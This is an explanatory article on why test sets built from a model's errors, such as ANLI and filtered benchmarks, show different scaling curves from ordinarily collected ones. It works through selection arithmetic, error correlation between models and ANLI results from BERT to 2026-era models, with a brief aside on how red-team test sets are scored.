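# Why adversarially collected test sets scale differently from naturally sampled ones

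## How test questions are collected with and without a model in the loop

A benchmark, or test set, is a fixed collection of questions with official answers that researchers use to compare AI models. For most language benchmarks, people wrote or gathered the questions without consulting any model. Some researchers instead let the question writers see a model's answers as they write, and keep the questions that the model gets wrong. Even when two tests made in these different ways cover the same skill, their scores can start to climb at different model sizes and rise at different speeds as models grow. The difference matters for safety testing, because AI laboratories build many of their safety tests from prompts that once made some model misbehave.

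### Ordinary collection

Both methods have been tried on natural language inference, a reading task in which the model receives two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral covers everything else. Take the premise "The ferry left the island at noon with forty passengers aboard." The hypothesis "A boat departed in the middle of the day" is an entailment. "The ferry stayed in harbour until evening" is a contradiction. "Most of the passengers were tourists" is neutral, since it could be true or false given the premise.

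*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a set of some 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Four more workers then labelled each test pair, and the label that at least three of the five people chose became the official one. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same procedure for a second set, MNLI, but took its premises from ten kinds of text, including telephone transcripts, travel guides and fiction.

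Paid workers wrote every hypothesis in SNLI and MNLI to fit a label, so data like this is only loosely "naturally sampled", as researchers sometimes describe it. It differs from adversarially collected data only in that no model was answering while the workers wrote. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), who built a web platform for adversarial collection, concede in *Dynabench* that crowdsourced text of any sort is likely to have unnatural qualities. There may be nothing better to sample for inference, because tasks that need two related texts often have no natural distribution that isolates the skill in question, as Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*

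Search queries come closer to a natural sample. For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues started from real Google queries but kept only those that had eight or more words, came from several users within a short time, fitted certain grammatical patterns, and returned a Wikipedia page among the top five results. Bowman and Dahl add that people tend to ask a product what they believe it can answer. "Ordinary collection" is therefore a safer name than "natural sampling", because it implies only that nobody chose the questions by looking at a model's errors.

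### Adversarial collection, step by step

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure used to build the inference test ANLI. Each round starts with an adversary model, whose errors determine which questions are kept. In the first round, this was BERT-Large, a Google language model that the researchers had trained on SNLI and MNLI. A crowd worker receives a passage and a target label, then writes a hypothesis that fits the label but that the model may get wrong. The worker immediately sees the probability the model assigns to each label.

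Suppose the passage is the ferry sentence and the target label is entailment. The worker first tries "A boat departed in the middle of the day", and the model labels it correctly. The worker then tries "More than three dozen people were on the water just after midday." This also follows from the passage, but a reader has to compare forty with three dozen and work out where the passengers were. The model labels it neutral, so the worker stops and writes a short note on what may have caused the error. ANLI's workers had five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds, and they earned a bonus for each model error that other people confirmed.

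That confirmation is needed because the writer, rather than the model, may be wrong. Two other people check the label. If both agree with the writer, the question stays. If they split, a third person breaks the tie, and if the disagreement remains, the researchers discard the question. The check is meant to catch label errors, which are questions whose official answer is wrong or open to dispute. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would answer no, but some people, including regulators, have argued yes. A worker with a bonus at stake has some reason to favor such cases, and without verification the procedure would count a model's sensible answer as a failure.

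Nie and colleagues then built the test set entirely from verified model errors. The training set also included questions that the model had answered correctly. They had some workers write only for the test set, so that later models could not score higher by learning particular writers' habits. They then trained a stronger model on the collected questions and older data, and started the next round against it with new passages.

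From the second round on, the adversary was a group of models that differed only in the random seed used in training, and the software picked one for each turn to keep workers from exploiting the weak spots of a single copy. This deals with one source of model-specific errors, which are mistakes that an equally able but differently built model would often avoid. It does less about weaknesses that all the copies share because they have the same design and training text.

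The rules for collecting questions vary with the task. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, collected reading-comprehension questions whose answers are stretches of text in a passage, so they had to define when a model's answer was wrong. They counted it as correct if its word overlap with the writer's answer, measured by the F1 score, exceeded 40 per cent. They kept a question in the test set if at least one of three other people could produce a matching answer. This rule is less lenient relative to ANLI's than it looks, because a verifier who guesses among ANLI's three labels will agree with the writer a third of the time, while one who guesses a stretch of text will rarely match the writer's answer.

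In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model in the loop. Both groups received the same passages and the same base pay. The only differences were that the first group worked with a live model, was told to fool it and earned a bonus for doing so.

Kiela and colleagues argue that, for systems that will do critical work among people, the average case, which ordinary test sets approximate, is much less interesting than the worst case. Adversarial collection is meant to find the worst case, but it finds only the worst failures that a particular group of writers could cause in a particular model in a few attempts.

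### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering is a cheaper method that starts from existing questions. Researchers remove the questions that are easy for a model and keep the rest. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) analyses AFLite, a widely used filtering algorithm.

The algorithm first needs a numerical representation of every question, which the researchers take from a language model after training it on a small part of the data. It then splits the remaining questions at random many times. For each split it trains a simple classifier, usually a linear one, on one part and has it predict the answers in the other. Every question thus collects a set of predictions from classifiers that never trained on it, and its predictability score is

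p(i) = correct predictions for question i ÷ all predictions for question i.

AFLite scores each question by the fraction of classifiers predicting its answer that get it right, so if forty-five out of fifty are correct, the score is 0.9. It removes the highest-scoring questions above a set threshold, up to a fixed number per pass, then repeats the scoring and removal on the remaining questions. It stops when too few questions clear the threshold or the set has shrunk to its target size.

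Filtering is meant to remove questions that a classifier can answer from superficial patterns, such as a word that appears mostly in contradictions. However, it can only select from questions that people have already written. A worker in an adversarial round can see how the model responds, drop approaches that fail to fool it and develop ones that work, and may write a sentence that no ordinary writer would have thought of. Filtering also adds no new human check, so the remaining labels are no more reliable than before.

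Researchers do not use these names consistently. Bartolo and colleagues distinguish offline filtering from annotation with a live model, as do Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Bowman and Dahl use "adversarial filtering" for all of these methods, including those behind ANLI and Dynabench.

### Chance level, scaling curves and saturation

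The chance level of a test is the expected score from random guessing. It is 25 per cent on four-option questions, and one third on an inference test whose three labels are equally common. A scaling curve plots the score against model size, training compute or general ability. On many benchmarks the curve is roughly S-shaped, flat while the questions are too hard, then steep, then flat again near the top.

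Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model this shape with a logistic function running from 0 to 100 per cent. They note that real tests can start above zero because of guessing and level off below 100 per cent because of errors in the benchmark. With both allowances written in, the curve is

score = c + (u − c) · σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's ability, D the difficulty of the test, c the chance level and u the highest score that the official answers permit. On a three-label test in which 6 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a flawless model would score 94 per cent, and a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty would score about 64 per cent, halfway between c and u. Changing D moves the steep part of the curve left or right. The slope α depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. The score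 rises within a narrow band of ability if the questions are all about equally hard, and more gradually if they range from trivial to very hard. Two tests of one skill can differ in both D and α, in which case their scores rise at different times and speeds.

The formula treats ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one involving images. The simplification is harder to justify for adversarially collected tests, because a question may be included partly due to a quirk of the adversary model that a single number can't capture.

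Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call it stagnation. A new adversarial test on which every leading model scores at chance has stagnated in this sense. It cannot rank the models yet, but their scores have plenty of room to rise and separate.

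How soon a test counts as saturated depends a good deal on how sampling error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the sampling error of that gap. By default, they calculate the error as though the test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating their analysis. If a test has 1,000 questions, a best score of 92 per cent and a fifth-best of 88, the gap is about half a standard error under the default rule, and the models are indistinguishable. With all 1,000 questions counted, the gap is about three standard errors, and the test still separates the models.

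### Red-team test sets

Red teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. A red-team test set is a fixed set of prompts that drew such behaviour from some model, or that people wrote for that purpose. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of prompts to which a model responds harmfully. The curve therefore falls as models become safer, and the test set is saturated when the best models all score near zero.

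When the developers keep only prompts that drew a harmful response, they are collecting adversarially, with the harmful response in place of a wrong label. The scores have to be read differently for two reasons. There is no chance level comparable to the one third in an inference test, and a model that refused every request would score perfectly while being useless. The correct answer is also less clear-cut, because a person or a grading model has to judge whether a response was harmful.

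### What "scale" refers to

"Scale" may mean the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training), the compute used in training, or, more loosely, general ability of the kind Ho and colleagues estimate from many benchmarks at once. These often rise together, but one can rise without the others. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text and then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text, does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. Two models with the same pretraining loss may therefore score quite differently after that stage.

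The causes of a difference in scores are hard to separate, even between ANLI's own rounds. Between the first and second rounds, the researchers replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model of similar design, and also added the first round's questions to the training data. Models from different years differ in many more ways. The newer model is usually larger and has had more compute and different later training. It may have trained on questions that fooled earlier models, since Nie and colleagues published their training questions along with the test. The test questions were also chosen to defeat the older model, so the newer one could score higher even if it were no more able. To isolate scale, a researcher needs a family of models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes, and even within such a family, parameters and compute usually grow together.

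## What selecting on one model's errors does to a scaling curve

Suppose a researcher takes a large pool of ordinary questions, keeps only those that an adversary model, R, gets wrong, and tests another model, M, on them. This is simpler than adversarial collection because nobody writes new questions, so it isolates the effect of selection. That effect on M's score can be worked out with arithmetic.

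### The lowest score that selection allows

M's score on the shortened test is the share of R's failures that M answers correctly, written P(M right | R wrong). Let err(R) and err(M) be the two models' error rates on the full pool. The only kept questions that M misses are those that both models miss, so

P(M right | R wrong) = 1 − P(both wrong) / err(R).

M cannot share more errors with R than it makes altogether. P(both wrong) is therefore at most err(M), and

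P(M right | R wrong) ≥ 1 − err(M) / err(R).

If R misses 200 questions in a pool and M misses 100, M must answer at least 100 of R's 200 failures correctly, even if R also missed every question that M missed. A model with half of R's error rate therefore scores at least 50 per cent on R's failures, however similar the two models are. If M makes at least as many errors as R, it could miss all of R's failures.

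M's actual score exceeds the bound by P(R right and M wrong) / err(R). When M is the more accurate model, Mania and Sra (2020) call the numerator the dominance probability. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, they calculated it for every pair of 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard photo-labelling benchmark. It was below 9 per cent for all pairs and below 5 per cent for 76 per cent of them, and it shrank as the gap in accuracy widened. A dominance probability of 5 per cent puts M 10 points above the bound if R misses half the pool, but 29 points above it if R misses only 17.5 per cent. The bound is a fair estimate of a strong model's score on a test built against a weak model, but a loose estimate when both models are strong.

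### A worked example

A hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions contains 800 easy, 150 hard and 50 mislabelled ones. A model is marked right on a mislabelled question only if it gives the answer key's wrong answer. Model R is marked right on 95 per cent of the easy questions, 40 per cent of the hard ones and 10 per cent of the mislabelled ones, so it scores 82.5 per cent. Its 175 failures consist of 40 easy questions, 90 hard ones and 45 mislabelled ones.

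If the other models' errors are independent of R's within each group, an equally able model gets 38 of the 40 easy failures right, 36 of the 90 hard ones and on average 4.5 of the 45 mislabelled ones, or 44.9 per cent of the total. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Mislabelled | Score on the full pool | Score on R's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80% | 30% | 10% | 69.0% | 36.3% |
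| R | 95% | 40% | 10% | 82.5% | 0% |
| Equally able model | 95% | 40% | 10% | 82.5% | 44.9% |
| Stronger model | 99% | 80% | 5% | 91.5% | 65.1% |
| Right on every valid question | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 74.3% |

The bound for the stronger model is 51.1 per cent. The remaining 14 points come from questions that R got right and the stronger model got wrong.

The equally able model scores 44.9 per cent where R scores zero, despite having no more ability. Even the weaker model beats R by 36 points. This is regression to the mean, because R missed each question partly due to its difficulty and partly due to bad luck or some quirk of R's own, and a different model shares only the difficulty. If a chart shows R and its successor as two points on a scaling curve, much of the rise may come simply from changing models. Red-team test sets have the same problem. If developers keep only prompts that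 drew a harmful response from R, the attack success rate against R is 100 per cent by construction, and almost any other model will look safer.

R itself would do better than zero if its answers vary from one run to the next. For two equally accurate models whose right and wrong answers correlate at ρ, P(both wrong) = err² + ρ · err · (1 − err), and the score of one on the other's failures works out as

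accuracy × (1 − ρ).

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers by the same model. If the same correlation held for R, which has an accuracy of 82.5 per cent, R would score 16.5 per cent on a second attempt at the questions it got wrong, with no change to the model.

Selecting on R's errors also makes the scaling curve steeper above R's level and flatter below it. Between the equally able model and the stronger one, the score rises 9 points on the full pool and 20 points on R's failures. Hard questions make up 15 per cent of the pool but 51 per cent of the failures, so progress on them counts more than three times as much. Between the weaker model and the equally able one, the score rises 13.5 points on the pool but only 8.6 on the failures, because most of that improvement is on easy questions, most of which R answered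 correctly.

Label errors lower the ceiling. Mislabelled questions are 5 per cent of the pool but 26 per cent of R's failures, so a model that is right on every valid question still scores only 74.3 per cent. Stronger adversaries make the problem worse, because they make fewer genuine errors but still disagree with the wrong official answers. If the stronger model in the table served as the adversary, more than half of its failures would be mislabelled, and the ceiling would drop to 44 per cent. Real filtering shows a related pattern, with people agreeing less often on the labels of questions that stronger adversaries leave. If human verifiers caught four in five of the mislabelled questions among R's failures, the ceiling would rise from 74.3 to 93.5 per cent.

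Some developers keep only questions that several models all fail. If a second adversary as able as R, with independent errors within each group, also has to fail, about 97 questions remain, 42 per cent of them mislabelled, so the ceiling is 58 per cent. A third model of the same ability scores 28.5 per cent, a smaller jump than with one adversary. The bound now uses the rate at which all the adversaries fail together instead of err(R), and that rate can be much lower. Chen found that the best of 15 models missed 7.7 per cent of a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, while all 15 missed the same 3.3 per cent. Arithmetic alone guarantees a new model points on that remainder only if its overall error rate is below 3.3 per cent. Chen also proves that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail at once, so that rate has to be measured directly.

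### When people write new questions

The bound assumes that both error rates are measured on the pool that supplied the questions. Adversarial collection has no such pool, because the question writers adapt to R as they go. If they discover that R often makes errors when comparing quantities, they may fill the new test with comparisons that ordinary questions rarely require. M may often get these wrong too, and its low error rate on ordinary questions would not reveal this.

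The identity still holds for all the questions the writers tried, including those R answered correctly. Suppose R fails on 30 per cent of these questions and the stronger model from the table fails on 24 per cent. The bound is then 20 per cent, compared with 51 per cent if calculated from the error rates on the ordinary pool. To calculate the right figure, a researcher would also have to run the stronger model on the questions R answered correctly.

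Mania and Sra give examples of how far scores can diverge between two distributions of questions. In one example, three models score 60, 70 and 80 per cent on the original distribution, and each model correctly answers every question that the weaker ones do. This is also true on a second distribution, but the scores there are 50, 90 and 90 per cent, so the gap between the first two models grows from ten points to forty and the gap between the last two shrinks from ten points to zero.

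They also prove that if the models are ordered in this way and two distributions are close enough, the models' accuracies on the two must lie close to a straight line. The distributions are close enough if no pattern of successes and failures among any three models is much rarer or much more common in one than in the other, ignoring cases where all three are right or all three are wrong. ImageNet and a later replication of it, ImageNetV2, meet this condition, with pattern frequencies changing by roughly a third in either direction. A test selected on R's errors violates it for any trio that includes R, because the test contains no examples that R gets right. The straight lines that researchers have found between ordinary tests and their replications therefore give no reason to expect one between an ordinary test and an adversarial one.

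### Related models share errors

The worked example assumed that another model would not repeat R's particular mistakes. The more of them it repeats, the smaller the jump. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that pairs of ImageNet models were right or wrong together on 85 per cent of images, against 62 per cent if their errors had been independent. At that rate of agreement, two models with the group's average accuracy of 75.6 per cent would each be right on about 31 per cent of the other's failures.

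Chen's figures for language models are the most directly usable, because they measure whether two models fail on the same question, whatever wrong answers they give. Among the 15 models, all current in mid-2026, the average correlation was 0.46 on the easier mix of benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. Correlations were slightly higher within families than across them, at 0.53 against 0.46 on the easier mix and 0.40 against 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Using the figures for the easier mix and R's accuracy of 82.5 per cent, the formula predicts that an equally accurate model from another family would correctly answer about 45 per cent of the questions R failed, and one from R's own family about 39 per cent. The calculation is rough, since the models Chen compared were not all equally accurate, but it suggests that sharing a developer shrinks the jump only modestly.

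Sharing a pretrained model with the adversary seems to matter more. When Phang and colleagues filtered tests with an adversary built on one pretrained model, other versions of that model fell several places in the rankings, except for the weakest, which had no room to fall and stayed in place. The second and third rounds of ANLI used versions of RoBERTa-large as adversaries. On those rounds, Phang and colleagues' own RoBERTa-large scored well below chance, while most other models scored at about chance. They had trained it separately and on somewhat different data, so training the same pretrained model again does not make the result independent of the adversary.

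A developer who tests successive models built on one base could therefore see low scores for several releases, followed by a late rise. If the test was made by selection alone, shared errors can delay that rise only until a new model's error rate on the pool falls well below R's, because the bound then guarantees a higher score.

Outsiders may not know which models are related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

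### Whether abler models share more errors

Two large studies from 2025 found that errors become more similar as models improve. Kim and colleagues analysed 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 per cent on the second, compared with 33 and about 13 per cent for random choice. More accurate pairs agreed on wrong answers more often, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures and similar size.

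This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, which determines M's score on R's failures. The two quantities can differ widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, those that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. So at least one other model must have been right on about five in six of the questions the best model failed.

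A measure that comes closer is error consistency, defined as

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent given their accuracies. For two equally accurate models, k equals the correlation ρ used above. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined it to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each option. They sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy on both benchmarks they used.

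Part of this similarity may arise because some questions are harder for all models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues used, with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. The excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues, by contrast, had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder.

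The worked example shows why a baseline that ignores question difficulty can mislead. R and the equally able model have independent errors within each group, yet their right and wrong answers correlate at 0.46 over the whole pool, because both do well on easy questions and badly on the rest. This matches Chen's average for the easier benchmarks, so a correlation of this size does not prove that models share quirks. The correlation can also rise with ability even if models share no quirks. Two models as able as the stronger one in the table, again with independent errors within each group, correlate at 0.56, because mislabelled questions make up more of their remaining errors. Label errors might explain some of the trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues observed, though their studies do not show how much.

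Jo and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake. If all the models in a sample share a weakness, the statistical model treats the affected questions as hard and doesn't detect the weakness. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found hardly any excess correlation, but it emerged as they added models from other developers. Among the mostly open models on the second leaderboard, two clusters remained that followed the models' origins more closely than their strengths in particular subjects. The researchers take this as evidence of some real dependence.

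In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, sampling five answers per question. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance and for how tempting each question's wrong answers were to the other models. Separately, they used a compression program to compare the sequential patterns in the models' open-ended writing. The corrected rate of shared errors averaged 0.17 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 among the pairs with the least similar. The correction does not account for some questions being harder for all models, so these figures too may include shared difficulty.

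The highest correlation between different models' errors, 0.77, comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). Those errors were in predicting real events, and every forecaster gets a surprising event wrong, so the figure is not comparable with correlations on questions that have a knowable answer.

A test's format also affects how many failures all models share. On MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, all 67 models in Chen's larger pool missed the same 5.2 per cent of questions, nearly a third of the best model's errors. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, no question was missed by all 52 models. When Chen removed the options from 79 of those questions, every model missed the same 10. If dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck. Other things being equal, a multiple-choice test made from one model's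 failures should therefore show a larger jump than an open-ended one.

### What each effect predicts

If a rise in scores comes from replacing R, the model whose errors selected the questions, then R should score near zero, or at least below chance, while an equally able and unrelated model scores well above it. A model built on R's base should score between the two, and so should R itself on a second run. The gap should already appear among models that predate the test. Later models may have trained on the published failures, which can also raise their scores on the selected questions without a matching gain on ordinary ones.

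The steeper slope should appear among models that were never used as the adversary. If two sizes from one family are both more accurate than R, the larger should beat the smaller by more points on the selected test than on the ordinary one. If both are much less accurate than R, the larger should beat the smaller by fewer points on the selected test. Comparing R with one later model cannot isolate the slope, because the difference between their scores also includes the jump.

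If disputed labels lower the highest achievable score on an adversarial test, the best models should level off below their scores on the ordinary test and miss many of the same questions, often with the same answer. Human reviewers should find more disputed labels among those questions than in a random sample, and correcting them should raise the models' scores. If the reviewers confirm the labels, the models have not reached the highest achievable score, and more capable models should continue to improve.

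The writers' influence is easiest to detect when a model scores lower than selection alone could explain. If R scores 80 per cent on an ordinary test and M scores 90, M must answer at least half of the questions R misses correctly. A score of 35 per cent on the adversarial test would therefore mean that the writers had found weaknesses both models share but ordinary questions seldom expose, or that they had introduced more label errors.

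## Natural language inference: ANLI beside SNLI and MNLI

Natural language inference is a good task for checking these predictions because its ordinary and adversarial tests use the same three labels, and Nie and colleagues scored each adversary model on all of the tests. Later researchers have added results for models released up to 2026.

### Three rounds and three adversaries

Each round of ANLI followed the procedure described earlier, but the adversary, its training questions and the passages changed.

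| Round | Adversary | Its training questions | Passages | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia | 1,000 |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa-large | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | New passages from Wikipedia | 1,000 |
| 3 | Several copies of RoBERTa-large | The same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides | 1,200 |

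The researchers recast FEVER, a collection of factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia, as inference questions. In round 3, they used a wider range of sources to test how well the adversary model performed on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Human checkers agreed with the writer's label 86.1 per cent of the time in round 1 of ANLI, 84.6 in round 2 and 83.9 in round 3. The figures for SNLI and MNLI are 85.8 and 85.2, so ANLI's labels were about as clear to human readers. All three labels are equally common in each test set, so chance accuracy is 33.3 per cent.

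### What happened when one model replaced another

Nie and colleagues trained three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on various mixtures of questions. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Training questions | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (round 1 adversary) | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| BERT | The same, plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
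| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa (round 2 adversary) | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa (round 3 adversary) | The same, plus round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| BERT | All of these, plus round 3 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| RoBERTa | All of these, plus round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| XLNet | All of these, plus round 3 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 | 89.6 |

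Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, with the same training questions, raised the ANLI round 1 score from 0 to 47.6 per cent but MNLI accuracy by only 4.1 points. Selecting questions that BERT got wrong could alone account for much of the jump. BERT missed 13.3 per cent of MNLI and RoBERTa 9.2 per cent, so if ANLI's writers had drawn their questions from a pool like MNLI, RoBERTa would score at least 31 per cent by the bound derived earlier.

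On rounds 2 and 3 the order reverses. RoBERTa is the better model on both ordinary tests, but with the same training questions it scored 25.4 and 22.1 per cent, below BERT's 28.9 and 28.8. From BERT to RoBERTa, accuracy therefore rises steeply on round 1 and falls on round 2. Both rounds use the same kind of Wikipedia passage and differ mainly in which model's errors the researchers kept.

Training on all three rounds did not remove this handicap. When trained on the same examples, RoBERTa outscored BERT by 5 points on MNLI and 16.4 on round 1, but by less than a point on rounds 2 and 3. XLNet, which had not been used as an adversary, scored below RoBERTa on SNLI and MNLI but 3.9 points above it on round 3. Phang and colleagues saw a similar handicap among the eighteen models they tested on ANLI.

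Training on the failures also raised scores substantially. Adding round 1's training questions raised BERT's round 1 score from 0 to 44.2 per cent, with no gain on MNLI. Some of that rise would have come from retraining alone, but Nie and colleagues did not report a score for a copy retrained without the new questions. For RoBERTa, adding round 2's training questions raised the round 2 score from 19.3 to 44.3 per cent and the MNLI score by 0.1 points.

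It is unclear how much of this gain came from better inference. Nie and colleagues also trained a version of RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. When trained on all the datasets, it scored 46.3 per cent on round 2 and 42.8 on round 3, within three points of the version that was also given the passages. Most of what RoBERTa learned from those rounds may therefore have been how writers tend to phrase a hypothesis for each label.

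Some of it probably came from the habits of particular writers. Models trained on all three rounds scored 3 to 5 points lower on questions from workers who wrote only for the test set than on the test set as a whole, while BERT and RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored about the same on both. Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible, but this is the pattern one would expect if the models trained on all three rounds had learned writers' habits.

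### Why a score below chance points to shared errors

RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 22.1 per cent on round 3, about eight standard errors below chance. A model can score this far below chance only if it favours particular wrong labels. This version of RoBERTa was not used to collect either of the later rounds, so it must have been repeating the adversary's errors.

The adversary's score on its own round is weaker evidence, because the collection procedure forces it to be low, but it is lower than the procedure requires. In rounds 2 and 3, a question had to fool only the copy of RoBERTa that the software had picked for that turn. Suppose there were four copies, each right on five in six of the writers' attempts, and that their failures were unrelated. Any one copy would get zero on the quarter of the questions that were kept because they had fooled it, and five in six on the rest,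 or about 62 per cent overall. If it guessed at random on the rest, it would get 25 per cent overall. The measured scores were 19.3 and 20.4 per cent. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers had found weaknesses of the whole model class, although the writers fooled the round 2 adversary less than half as often as they had fooled BERT.

BERT also scored below chance on the two later rounds, by about three standard errors. Its pretraining differed from RoBERTa's, but both models were trained for inference on SNLI and MNLI, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes.

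A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 71.8 per cent on SNLI and 62 per cent on MNLI without seeing a premise. On ANLI it scored between 29 and 33 per cent, mostly close to chance but well above the full model on rounds 2 and 3. The full model's lowest scores must therefore be partly due to how it related the hypothesis to the premise.

### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

Later language models could attempt ANLI from a written prompt, without separate training on inference questions. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 in eight sizes. With fifty solved examples in the prompt, the seven smaller versions, which had up to 13 billion parameters, scored at about chance on all three rounds. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 36.8 per cent on round 1, 34.0 on round 2 and 40.2 on round 3, and only the round 3 score was clearly above chance.

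Tripling GPT-3's parameter count did not help much. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports ANLI round 2 scores for a 530-billion-parameter model: 36.6 per cent with no examples in the prompt, 39.7 with one and 39.6 with several. GPT-3 had scored 35.4, 33.9 and 34.0 under the same conditions. InfoBERT, a far smaller model trained specifically on inference, had already reached 51.4.

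By 2024 prompted models had overtaken the trained ones. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six base models, which had been pretrained but not further trained to follow instructions. Three were Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three were from Mistral. On ANLI's round 3, the larger models far outperformed a BERT trained on the task, and accuracy rose with size among the Llama models, but no model exceeded 70 per cent. On some of the other inference tests, the best models reached 80 to 90 per cent.

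Two papers from November 2026 give scores for newer models. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested a small and a larger model from each of three families on round 3. It reports macro-F1, the average of a model's separate scores on the three labels. Macro-F1 is usually close to accuracy when the labels are equally common.

| Models | Smaller, no examples | Larger, no examples | Smaller, with examples | Larger, with examples |
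|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | 46.5 | 60.0 | 51.9 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3, 4B and 30B | 47.0 | 60.5 | 53.2 | 64.1 |
| Phi-4-mini and Phi-4 | 45.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 | 63.9 |

The larger model leads by 13.5 to 16 points without examples. The figures with examples come from the best of several prompt designs, chosen after the results were known, so they are somewhat inflated. Even without examples, models of about 4 billion parameters now score higher than GPT-3 did with 175 billion parameters and fifty examples. Parameter count thus predicts ANLI scores poorly across model generations, though it still matters within a model family.

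*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compares model performance on MNLI and ANLI. The models received no examples, and all except Grok 4.7 had to answer without reasoning first.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
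| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 77.9 |

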